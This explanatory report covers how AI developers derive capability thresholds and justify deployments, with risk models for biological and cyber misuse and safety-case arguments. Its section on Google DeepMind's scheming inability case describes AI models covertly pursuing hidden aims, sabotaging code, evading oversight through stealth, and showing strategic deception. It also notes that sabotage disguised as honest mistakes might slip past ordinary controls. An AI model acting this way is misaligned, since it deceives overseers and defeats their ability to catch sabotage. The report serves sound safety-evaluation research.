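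| | Before | With the AI abilities, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. Righetti calculated them with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its plausible range and multiplies the values together. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. As a group, they thought the AI abilities would raise the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, with similarly wide ranges. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

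These figures can replace the invented numbers in the derivation. The AI abilities add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, or roughly 1 in 110, which is about 90 times the worked example's tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If risk grows in proportion to laboratory uplift, a developer with that tolerance would have to set its threshold at an uplift of about a tenth of a percentage point instead of ten points. If it set the threshold at ten points and treated everything below that as acceptable, it would be accepting a yearly risk of almost 1 in 100 from a model just under the threshold.

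The model also shows why a developer can't study each input alone. If AI made 10% of science graduates capable of the laboratory work and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead one graduate in a million became willing to try each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If both changes happened, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

Other researchers have asked experts for the final probability directly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the estimate was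 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and governments required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This suggests that a developer can't derive a capability threshold without making assumptions about defences outside its control.

### Models of cyber risk

There is much more data on cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build nine risk models, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The team first estimated these values for a world with little or no AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular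 tasks in two public hacking tests.

This supplies the link between test scores and harm that a capability threshold needs. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), presents the central question. An estimator must suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and then estimate how often a given type of attacker would succeed at a given step, with a minimum and a maximum.

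Answering such questions takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

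In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with the best AI available in late 2025 than without AI. The losses were significantly higher again if AI could solve every task in the two tests. No single input explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The uncertainty grew with the AI's ability, which makes it harder to set a threshold because the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI, which matters most.

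Estimated risk was lower with AI in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent benefit came from the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

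Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

### How good are the experts' estimates?

An early pilot shows how much experts can differ over a single input. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated how AI would change the success rate of one step in a cyber attack, which is 25% without AI. They thought it would rise to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve every task in one hacking test. If the attack had five such steps, the chance of completing all five would be about 1% using the 40% estimate and 12% using the 65% estimate.

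Researchers can rarely check such estimates against the truth, but the trial by Hong and colleagues gave them an opportunity. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them:

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
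| Forecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew the most about the work made the worst predictions, although the groups were small. A developer that had used the overall prediction in its risk model would have assumed an uplift of 15 percentage points and probably set its threshold much too low.

However, learning the result changed the final estimate only a little. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought the risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. By this estimate, 20 points of laboratory uplift add about 0.4 points to the yearly risk, while Righetti's model adds 0.9 points for an uplift of ten points. The two estimates use different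 laboratory tasks and definitions of an outbreak, but comparing them gives some idea of how much a derived threshold could depend on whom the developer consults.

Experts have also been wrong in the other direction. In the earlier survey of 46 experts, most thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The same experts forecast a yearly risk of 1.5% if AI had that ability, yet the later panel started from 0.3%. The panels answered slightly different questions, but the gap makes it hard to treat 1.5% as a stable estimate of the risk associated with that ability.

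Using AI systems in place of experts is cheaper but has its own problems. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and they predicted a much smaller increase in total risk. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which does not prove that they were accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI models converge on about 10% for existential risk from AI, while human experts remain divided. If the models learned from similar text, they may agree only because they repeat the same guess.

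The way risk models combine inputs can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three. In the worst case, the result is wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all point in the same direction, and a factor of about seven gives the same confidence in the result as a factor of three gives for each input. But if the same mistake, such as overrating novices, affects all three inputs, a factor of 27 is more realistic. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, most current risk models assume that inputs are independent, and this is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

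### Do the numbers give false precision?

A critic could reasonably say that a threshold derived from such estimates is a guess presented as a precise figure. In the worked example, Google DeepMind could assume 10 attempts a year instead of 20, halve the chance that the rest of the attack succeeds, and use a margin of five instead of ten. Each change would be easy to defend, but together they would raise the permitted laboratory uplift from 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could use this freedom to get the result it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can adjust all the estimates to reach a convenient total.

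The usual reply is that a capability threshold depends on the same guesses but doesn't show them. To decide whether a model adds enough expected harm to reach the biological CCL, Google DeepMind's staff need some idea of how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed. Stelling and colleagues observe that the company will operate with a risk tolerance whether or not it defines one. Outsiders can dispute the company's assumptions only if it writes them down. A police analyst could then challenge the number of attempts, and a biologist the laboratory success rate.

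This reply is convincing for models near a threshold, where a different guess could change the decision. Even a wide range can sometimes show whether a threshold is too high. Righetti estimates that the AI abilities in the scenario would add between 0.1 and 10 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Even the low end of this hundredfold range is ten times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. A developer with that tolerance would know that a threshold at those abilities was too high, but not by how much. If it tolerated 1 in 100, the limit would fall in the middle of the range, and the developer couldn't tell from the estimate whether the threshold was too high. A developer should therefore compare its limit with the whole range, and rely on the central figure only when the rest of the range would lead to the same decision.

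The reply is less convincing for a model far below the threshold, because the developer may not need the guesses. If the model doesn't raise an attacker's chance of success or prompt anyone new to try, it adds no risk, however many attempts there are each year.

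## Can a developer show that a model is unable to cause severe harm?

An inability argument is a safety case which holds that a model could not cause severe harm even if it, or its user, tried. A developer that can show this doesn't have to estimate how many people might try to misuse the model. This is the natural argument to make for a model below a capability threshold. Google DeepMind makes a very short version of it when it accepts models below its critical capability levels (CCLs) on the grounds that they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

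A full argument that a model is unable to cause severe harm has three main claims: causing the harm requires certain abilities, the developer's tests would reveal those abilities, and the model failed the tests. For example, Google DeepMind might argue that sabotaging a power station takes skill at finding flaws in industrial software, that a model with this skill would solve at least a few of 50 test problems, and that Larch, an imaginary new model, solved none. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, even if Larch is harmless.

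According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a developer whose model has the abilities needed to cause severe harm can argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Arguing that a model lacks these abilities is simpler, because the developer doesn't have to understand the model's aims or trust its safeguards.

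The argument works better for harms that a model would cause by itself than for misuse. A model that can't carry out an attack may still save a skilled attacker a month of work. For misuse, the developer must therefore show that the model can't help anyone enough to matter, which again requires deciding how much help is too much.

### What the developer has to write down

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

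Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer considers the risk unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. With help from experts, it chooses abilities that the model must not have. It then presents its test results, a report from outsiders who tried to get dangerous behaviour from the model, and a forecast of how much the model could improve with better tools.

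The sketch includes a buffer for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model has improved by more than the buffer allows, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

Buhl and colleagues write that a developer must do more than show that it followed its own safety framework. It must also justify its choice of thresholds and argue that models below them are safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind's acceptance rule doesn't require either.

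### A template for cyber attacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the steps of such an argument for cyber attacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step if the developer did not answer them.

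| Step | What the developer claims | Main evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Neither familiar nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | For novel attacks, monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline | Harm could arrive before the developer reacts |
| Paths to harm | The model can't help with the easiest harmful attacks | Expert analysis and outside review | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
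| Test tasks | A model that fails these tasks couldn't help in a real attack | Expert judgement and trials with people of different skill levels | The developer may choose tasks that its model does badly on |
| Results | The model scored below the limit | Test results and independent checks | The testers may have made errors |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of prompting, tools and further training | A hostile state may have better training data |

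In one path in the template, a person with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers would first measure how well such people do on hacking challenges with only an internet search, and how well cybersecurity apprentices do. The developer then has to show that the model doesn't raise non-experts to the apprentices' level.

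A model that took thousands of non-experts halfway to that level would therefore satisfy the claim. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs a fuller account of uplift, including how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent.

One suggestion is that developers test at least the "easiest" paths to severe harm, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but attackers differ in what they lack, so the developer has to look for the easiest path for each kind of attacker.

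The template also treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues recognise as a weakness. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the five claims in the table, and its doubts about them are independent. It can then be only 59% sure that all five are true. To be 90% sure of all five, it would need to be about 98% sure of each.

Unlike the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the template has no numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet reliably connect test results to such a number, and they assume that someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. A developer whose model helps attackers even a little still needs that limit.

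### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind has also published an inability argument, about misalignment instead of misuse. In May 2025, its researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They considered models that the company uses internally, which might sabotage code, research or human decisions if they schemed.

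They argued that a model would need situational awareness and stealth to do this. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, such as what it has access to. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. A scheming model would need basic situational awareness, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.

The high bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, the researchers' summary of their work, says that the code review and security monitoring companies already use usually prevent substantial sabotage by staff. If a company oversees AI systems equally well, only an exceptionally stealthy one could get past that oversight. A scheming model would need both abilities, so the researchers only had to show that it lacked one.

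The researchers wrote five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, a model had to pursue a hidden aim while doing an ordinary job, and the researchers compared its success with people's success on the same tasks. In the situational awareness tests, the model usually had to notice that its settings were limiting it and change them without being told to.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's situational awareness and stealth, with 50 attempts at each test. The model never succeeded on eight of the 11 situational awareness tests, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. Its success rates were low on three of the five stealth tests and about 44% and 35% on the other two, where it performed similarly to humans. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not competent enough at either ability to reach the company's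 critical capability level for misalignment.

A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 8% of the time. Missing such a low success rate matters less for scheming than for hacking in private, because one failed attempt at sabotage might expose the model.

The researchers expected the argument to work for only about four months, covering the immediate successors of the models they had tested. They called it an "early-game strategy" and planned to monitor models' written reasoning once models became capable of scheming.

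Google DeepMind used the same reasoning six months later. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in some limited circumstances. The company's experts judged that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company did repeat the tests, and the results were broadly similar to those for Gemini 2.5 models.

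An inability argument is attractive because it lets a developer accept worrying behaviour from a model that couldn't do much damage with it. But Google DeepMind had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, so it had not specified in advance how poorly a model had to perform before the company could dismiss evidence of deception.

Whether a model tends to scheme is a separate question from whether it can cause severe harm. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes tests that gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own alignment research software. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. A sound inability argument covers the model in all of these conditions.

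### What the external reviewers found

In April 2026, a team of six published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers spent about four person-months on the work and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. Reviewers who use it separate a case into claims, arguments and evidence, check what justifies each step, and search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. They accept the conclusion only when no remaining credible doubt could change it.

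The team members first read the safety case separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm and developed arguments against the case. They tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in this case either, and without a definition, nobody can check the argument. In another paper, the company had left the definition to society. The reviewers thought that it still had to specify which harms its case covered, and they adopted their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

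The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the case covered. "Internal deployment" might mean a few teams at Google DeepMind, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers modelled a deployed system as 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human overseers, and argued that the tests covered only the language model.

That slightly overstates the problem, since Google DeepMind's testers did add software to help the model plan and reflect. But a real deployment might also give the model information it failed to find in the tests. For example, a model doesn't need to work out which servers it controls if an engineer lists them in its instructions.

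The reviewers weighed the evidence by considering whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked an ability than if it had that ability. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

Some of the tests added little because they overlapped. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked for essentially the same behaviour, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model with the ability had a 50% chance of failing each test, it would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of failing 11 unrelated tests, but a 1 in 8 chance of failing three. The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to Google DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

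On their first reading, they also objected that the case treats the ability to scheme as all-or-nothing, although they didn't develop the point. This matters because, in Google DeepMind's own results, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in some tests nearly half the time and never succeeded in others, so it had part of the ability. The company would need to explain why a partly able model couldn't cause severe harm where oversight was poor.

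The reviewers list 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them. For example, it had noted that AI systems may act too fast for people to check, and that companies may oversee them less closely to save money. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk remained given these doubts or explain why that risk was acceptable.

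Several of the defeaters concern oversight, because the amount of stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. If engineers stop reading AI-written code carefully, a model that couldn't cause severe harm before might become able to, even if the model hasn't changed. Google DeepMind's case is therefore partly an argument about safeguards, though the company presents it as an inability argument.

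### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To justify its high bar for stealth, Google DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers disputed this by citing two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. Ordinary controls failed to stop either harmful change, so causing the harm required no stealth.

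Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion minimum, so it is not a counter-example by their standard. The CrowdStrike outage meets that standard, and it disproves the claim as Google DeepMind worded it.

The CrowdStrike outage weakens the argument behind the claim less than the claim itself, because the argument was about deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike's staff weren't trying to cause harm, and companies release a huge number of updates that cause none. A scheming model would have to work out which change would cause a disaster and still pass review. That takes technical skill and knowledge of the system, and it is far from obvious that Gemini 2.5 Pro had enough of either.

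However, if a company's controls let an honest mistake through, they may also let through sabotage that looks like an honest mistake. A model could then succeed with much less stealth than the best human saboteurs have. The CrowdStrike example therefore gives Google DeepMind a good reason to lower its threshold for stealth, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have met the lower threshold. Google DeepMind could also still rely on the model's poor situational awareness, if the tests for it were good enough.

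The reviewers briefly mention a case that fits the argument better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised positions that a trader had hidden while working under ordinary oversight. Google DeepMind had allowed that the most skilled humans might get past a company's controls, so it could reply that this trader was one of them, but it would need evidence for that.

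### How the researchers could reply

The researchers could fairly reply that their claim was narrower than the one the reviewers attacked. It covered harm from scheming by models available in May 2025, under oversight like that for human staff. They did not claim that the models were aligned, could not be misused or could never cause an accident like CrowdStrike's. They also wrote that the case would need to be reassessed as models improved, or if oversight turned out weaker than they had assumed.

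Google DeepMind's own wording caused some of the confusion. The text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm from scheming, and describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. But the main claim in the diagram of the case is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which leaves out both "scheming" and "almost certainly". The reviewers were right to object to this, but Google DeepMind could fix it by changing the wording.

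The researchers could also object to the standard of proof. The reviewers didn't know whether Google DeepMind had used the case to approve a deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it as if it had supported a deployment. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around 1 in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. A developer would need about 3 billion attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the probability was that low.

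No inability argument based on tests of behaviour could meet that standard, so the objection applies to any developer that makes one. The reviewers accept this and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They also call the tests thoughtful and their publication commendable, and they find Google DeepMind unusually explicit about its reasoning and some of its doubts. They could find so many weaknesses partly because the company had published its argument in enough detail to examine.

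The conclusion itself may well have been correct. An outside group that tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed. Another evaluator later found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. These findings also come from tests of behaviour, but the evaluators used their own methods.

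The reply is weaker once the company relies on the argument. A research paper can leave some doubts open if it acknowledges them, but Google DeepMind used the same reasoning in November 2025 to dismiss evidence of deception in a model it was releasing. It needed to answer those doubts or explain why it accepted the remaining risk.

### What a sound inability argument needs

The template and the review suggest six things that a sound inability argument must contain. For the claim that Larch can't contribute substantially to a severe cyber attack, they would look roughly like this:

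| Requirement | What Google DeepMind would have to provide for Larch |
|---|---|
| Defined harm | The size of attack that counts as severe, and how much added risk the company will accept |
| Complete paths to harm | The attackers, methods and targets it considered, and why it thinks the list includes every path that matters |
| A described system | The tools, memory and permissions Larch will have, who can use it and who will oversee it |
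| Elicitation evidence | How testers tried to bring out Larch's full ability, how often they tried and how they checked for deliberate underperformance |
| Answered defeaters | Evidence against each serious doubt, or an estimate of the risk it leaves and a reason to accept that risk |
| An expiry condition | A date, and the changes that would end the argument sooner |

A complete list of paths is probably the hardest of these to provide, because a developer can't prove that it has thought of everything. The reviewers recommend that outsiders do their own analysis and compare it with the developer's. Suppose outsiders find 15 paths to a severe cyber attack, and Google DeepMind's list includes 12 of them. The company has missed a fifth of those paths, so it may well have missed others that neither group found. If its list included all 15, that would be some evidence that the list was nearly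 complete, though both groups could have missed the same paths.

The description of the system determines what the tests have to cover. If users will give Larch long-term memory, a test that starts it afresh each time can't show what it will be able to do after a month of work. The company can either test Larch with memory or limit its argument to versions without memory.

A developer doesn't always need a new experiment to answer a defeater. If reviewers worry that attackers have better tools than the testers did, Google DeepMind could show that Larch still fails by a wide margin when testers give it partial solutions. If the company can't remove a doubt, it could estimate how likely the doubt is to be correct and how much harm would follow. The whole argument might take only a page or two for a model that fails even the easy tasks, but the company would have to answer each doubt in detail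 for a model that solves 11 of 12 hard challenges.

The expiry condition needs more than a date, because developers are always trying to make their models more capable. The reviewers point out that planning and situational awareness make a model both more useful and better at scheming. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already improved on Gemini 3 Pro's misalignment results by early 2026, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, although Google DeepMind judged it too inconsistent to reach the CCL.

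For Larch, the company could state that the argument expires after four months, or earlier if Larch gets a new set of tools, if access expands from staff to the public, or if any version completes one of the simulated attacks. It would also have to name someone who checks for these changes and can restrict access to Larch when one occurs. Buhl and colleagues expect that models will eventually have the dangerous abilities, and a developer will then need a different argument, such as one about its safeguards.

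## Can a developer argue that the added risk is small in context?

A developer that can't show its model is useless to attackers may still be able to show that it adds little risk. Attackers might already have a tool that helps them just as much, or the model might be much less capable than ones people have used for years. The developer might also point to safeguards, a release limited to a few people, or a record without serious incidents. With each of these arguments, the developer concedes that the model may have some dangerous ability, so the strength of the case depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with.

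### Comparable models

Suppose Larch, the imaginary new model, can help a novice with a cyber attack, but anyone can download a rival model that helps just as much and has no safeguards. An attacker who can't get Larch will use the rival, so Google DeepMind would prevent few attacks by withholding Larch.

Google DeepMind allows the argument that a deployment adds little risk for misuse when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also recommend weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The company accepts models that haven't reached any CCL without this argument, but it could use the same reasoning to justify them.

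Meta once made the comparison central to its policy. The framework that Meta (2025) published in February of that year reserved its highest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. The catastrophe also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that it was unclear whether a model would qualify if a small group of human experts could do the same thing. Meta also had a lower threshold for "significant uplift", at which it would not release a model without reducing the risk.

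Meta changed its test in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta mainly considers whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a scenario, which means being a material factor in it. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only part of the definition of the highest threshold. To decide whether a catastrophe is net new, Meta now considers what people could do without general-purpose AI. Under the old wording, Meta could count a rival's model as an existing tool, which could make Meta's model look harmless.

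### Fixed and moving baselines

With that change, Meta shifted from a moving baseline towards a fixed one. A moving baseline includes whatever AI models are available at the time, so it rises as developers release better ones. A fixed baseline stays at a chosen point, such as the tools of 2023 or a world without generative AI.

Imagine that five developers release models one after another, and that each model adds 2 percentage points to the chance that an attack succeeds:

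| | Chance of success | Added to the previous figure | Added to the figure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | – | – |
| First release | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second release | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third release | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth release | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth release | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

If every developer tolerates an increase of 3 percentage points over the models already available, all five releases are acceptable, even though together they raise the number of successful attacks from 10 to 110 a year, assuming 1,000 attempts. If the developers instead measure the increase from a world without AI, only the first release stays within the limit.

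The objection to a moving baseline is that each release makes the next one easier to justify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" when a developer justifies each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one.

Percentages can make the risk added by later releases look even smaller. The first and fifth releases each add 20 successful attacks a year, but the first triples the chance of success, while the fifth raises it by only 22%. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks.

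The Frontier Model Forum warns, however, that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the first four models are available to download, the fifth developer can prevent at most 2 of the 10 points by withholding its model.

A moving baseline helps to estimate how much one release would change the risk, and a fixed baseline shows how far the total risk has risen. A developer should publish both figures, because even a small addition may be unacceptable if the total is already too high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk.

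### Comparing a model with a competitor's

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks indicated they might compare their models with competitors'. To relax its safeguards because of a competitor's model, a developer would have to establish that that model has the dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

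All of this is hard to establish. Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a company knows much less about a competitor's model. Competitors may keep their safeguards secret, and some safeguards don't show in a model's behaviour. Even if the two models are equally capable, a second release may add risk by bringing in new users or by letting attackers combine two models with slightly different strengths.

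OpenAI's 2025 framework included some protection against abuse of this argument. According to Williams and colleagues, the company would publicly acknowledge that it had relaxed its safeguards and would keep them stronger than the other developer's. But if every other company only has to be more careful than the least careful one, standards can fall whenever that company lowers its own.

Other industries usually make the comparison differently. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce safety by arguing that more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

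The argument is most convincing when the other model is available to download, since nobody can withdraw it, and when someone has tested both models in the same way. It is least convincing when two companies each control their own model and cite the other's. Either company could then reduce the risk by adding safeguards, and the other could no longer use the argument.

### Distance from the frontier

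Many developers train models that are much weaker than the leading ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for them. A developer that adopts it treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if all of the following are true:

- The model is below a general capability threshold. It must score below set limits on broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the developer sets these limits conservatively below the best results of early 2024.
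- The model is below the pre-hazard thresholds, which are limits on inexpensive tests of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The developer sets them well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank but provides reference scores. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%, so a developer might set its limit at 45%. If a model fails any of the conditions, the developer must test it more thoroughly for dangerous abilities and adopt safeguards to match.

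A developer can make an inability argument by comparing its model with a stronger one. If the stronger model couldn't do much harm, a model that is worse at everything relevant probably can't either. A small company can use this argument to avoid the expense of a laboratory trial. The inference is sound if the two models have similar training, tools and kinds of release, and if the stronger model's risk was acceptable. A weaker model could still be more dangerous if anyone can download and retrain it, while the stronger one was available only through its developer's servers.

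It also matters that the comparison is with a fixed date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance, for open-weight releases "well below the frontier", but that level rises as the best models improve. If developers treated every model a year behind the best as safe, by April 2027 they could release a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which could usually take over the simulated company network.

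The inference fails for a specialised model, because its general ability is no longer a guide to its dangerous abilities. A small model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses might fail every question about history or mathematics, yet predict the effects of genetic changes better than any chatbot. It would be below the general capability threshold, and might also do badly on written questions about laboratory work. METR excludes models with this kind of training and notes that biological design tools may need further evaluation. METR has no similar exclusion for models specially trained to hack, so the developer would have to catch those with its cyber tests.

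Specialised models may also fall outside a developer's framework. Google DeepMind defines frontier models as those with general capabilities near or above those of its other models, though it may check weaker ones too. Meta also includes general-purpose models that are likely to be ahead in just one of its catastrophic risk areas.

### Safeguards on every model

A developer may argue that its ordinary safeguards are enough for a model with modest abilities. According to METR, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyber misuse because its models had scored below a human professional in outside tests. But a model less skilled than a professional can still help an amateur, so the argument also depends on how well the refusals work.

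Tests can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. In biology and chemistry, xAI would deploy a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. But a determined attacker will try several versions of the same question. If each version has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the company notices and closes the account first.

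Testing safeguards against people who are trying to get past them is therefore more informative. In an example for biological weapons, Meta would require at least 80% safe responses on an ordinary test but only 40% under typical attacks, so a model could meet the standard and still give unsafe answers to 60% of those attacks. Meta applies the standard only to models above its lowest risk tier, so outsiders may have no comparable figure for a sub-threshold model.

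### Limited release

If only a few people can use a model, its developer may not need to know exactly what the model can do. Google DeepMind can skip its full capability assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers, as long as its governance body judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level.

If one person in a million would misuse Larch for a severe attack, the chance that ten randomly chosen testers include such a person is 1 in 100,000, and vetting the testers should reduce it further. A billion users would include about 1,000 such people.

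This argument covers misuse but not all other risks. Meta thinks loss of control over an AI system may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use only by the developer's own staff. A thief could also steal the model's weights. The developer needs a new argument if it later opens the model to the public.

### A record without incidents

After release, a developer can monitor how people use its model. Google DeepMind may accept weaker safeguards for a model if data suggest that people rarely attempt the misuse in question.

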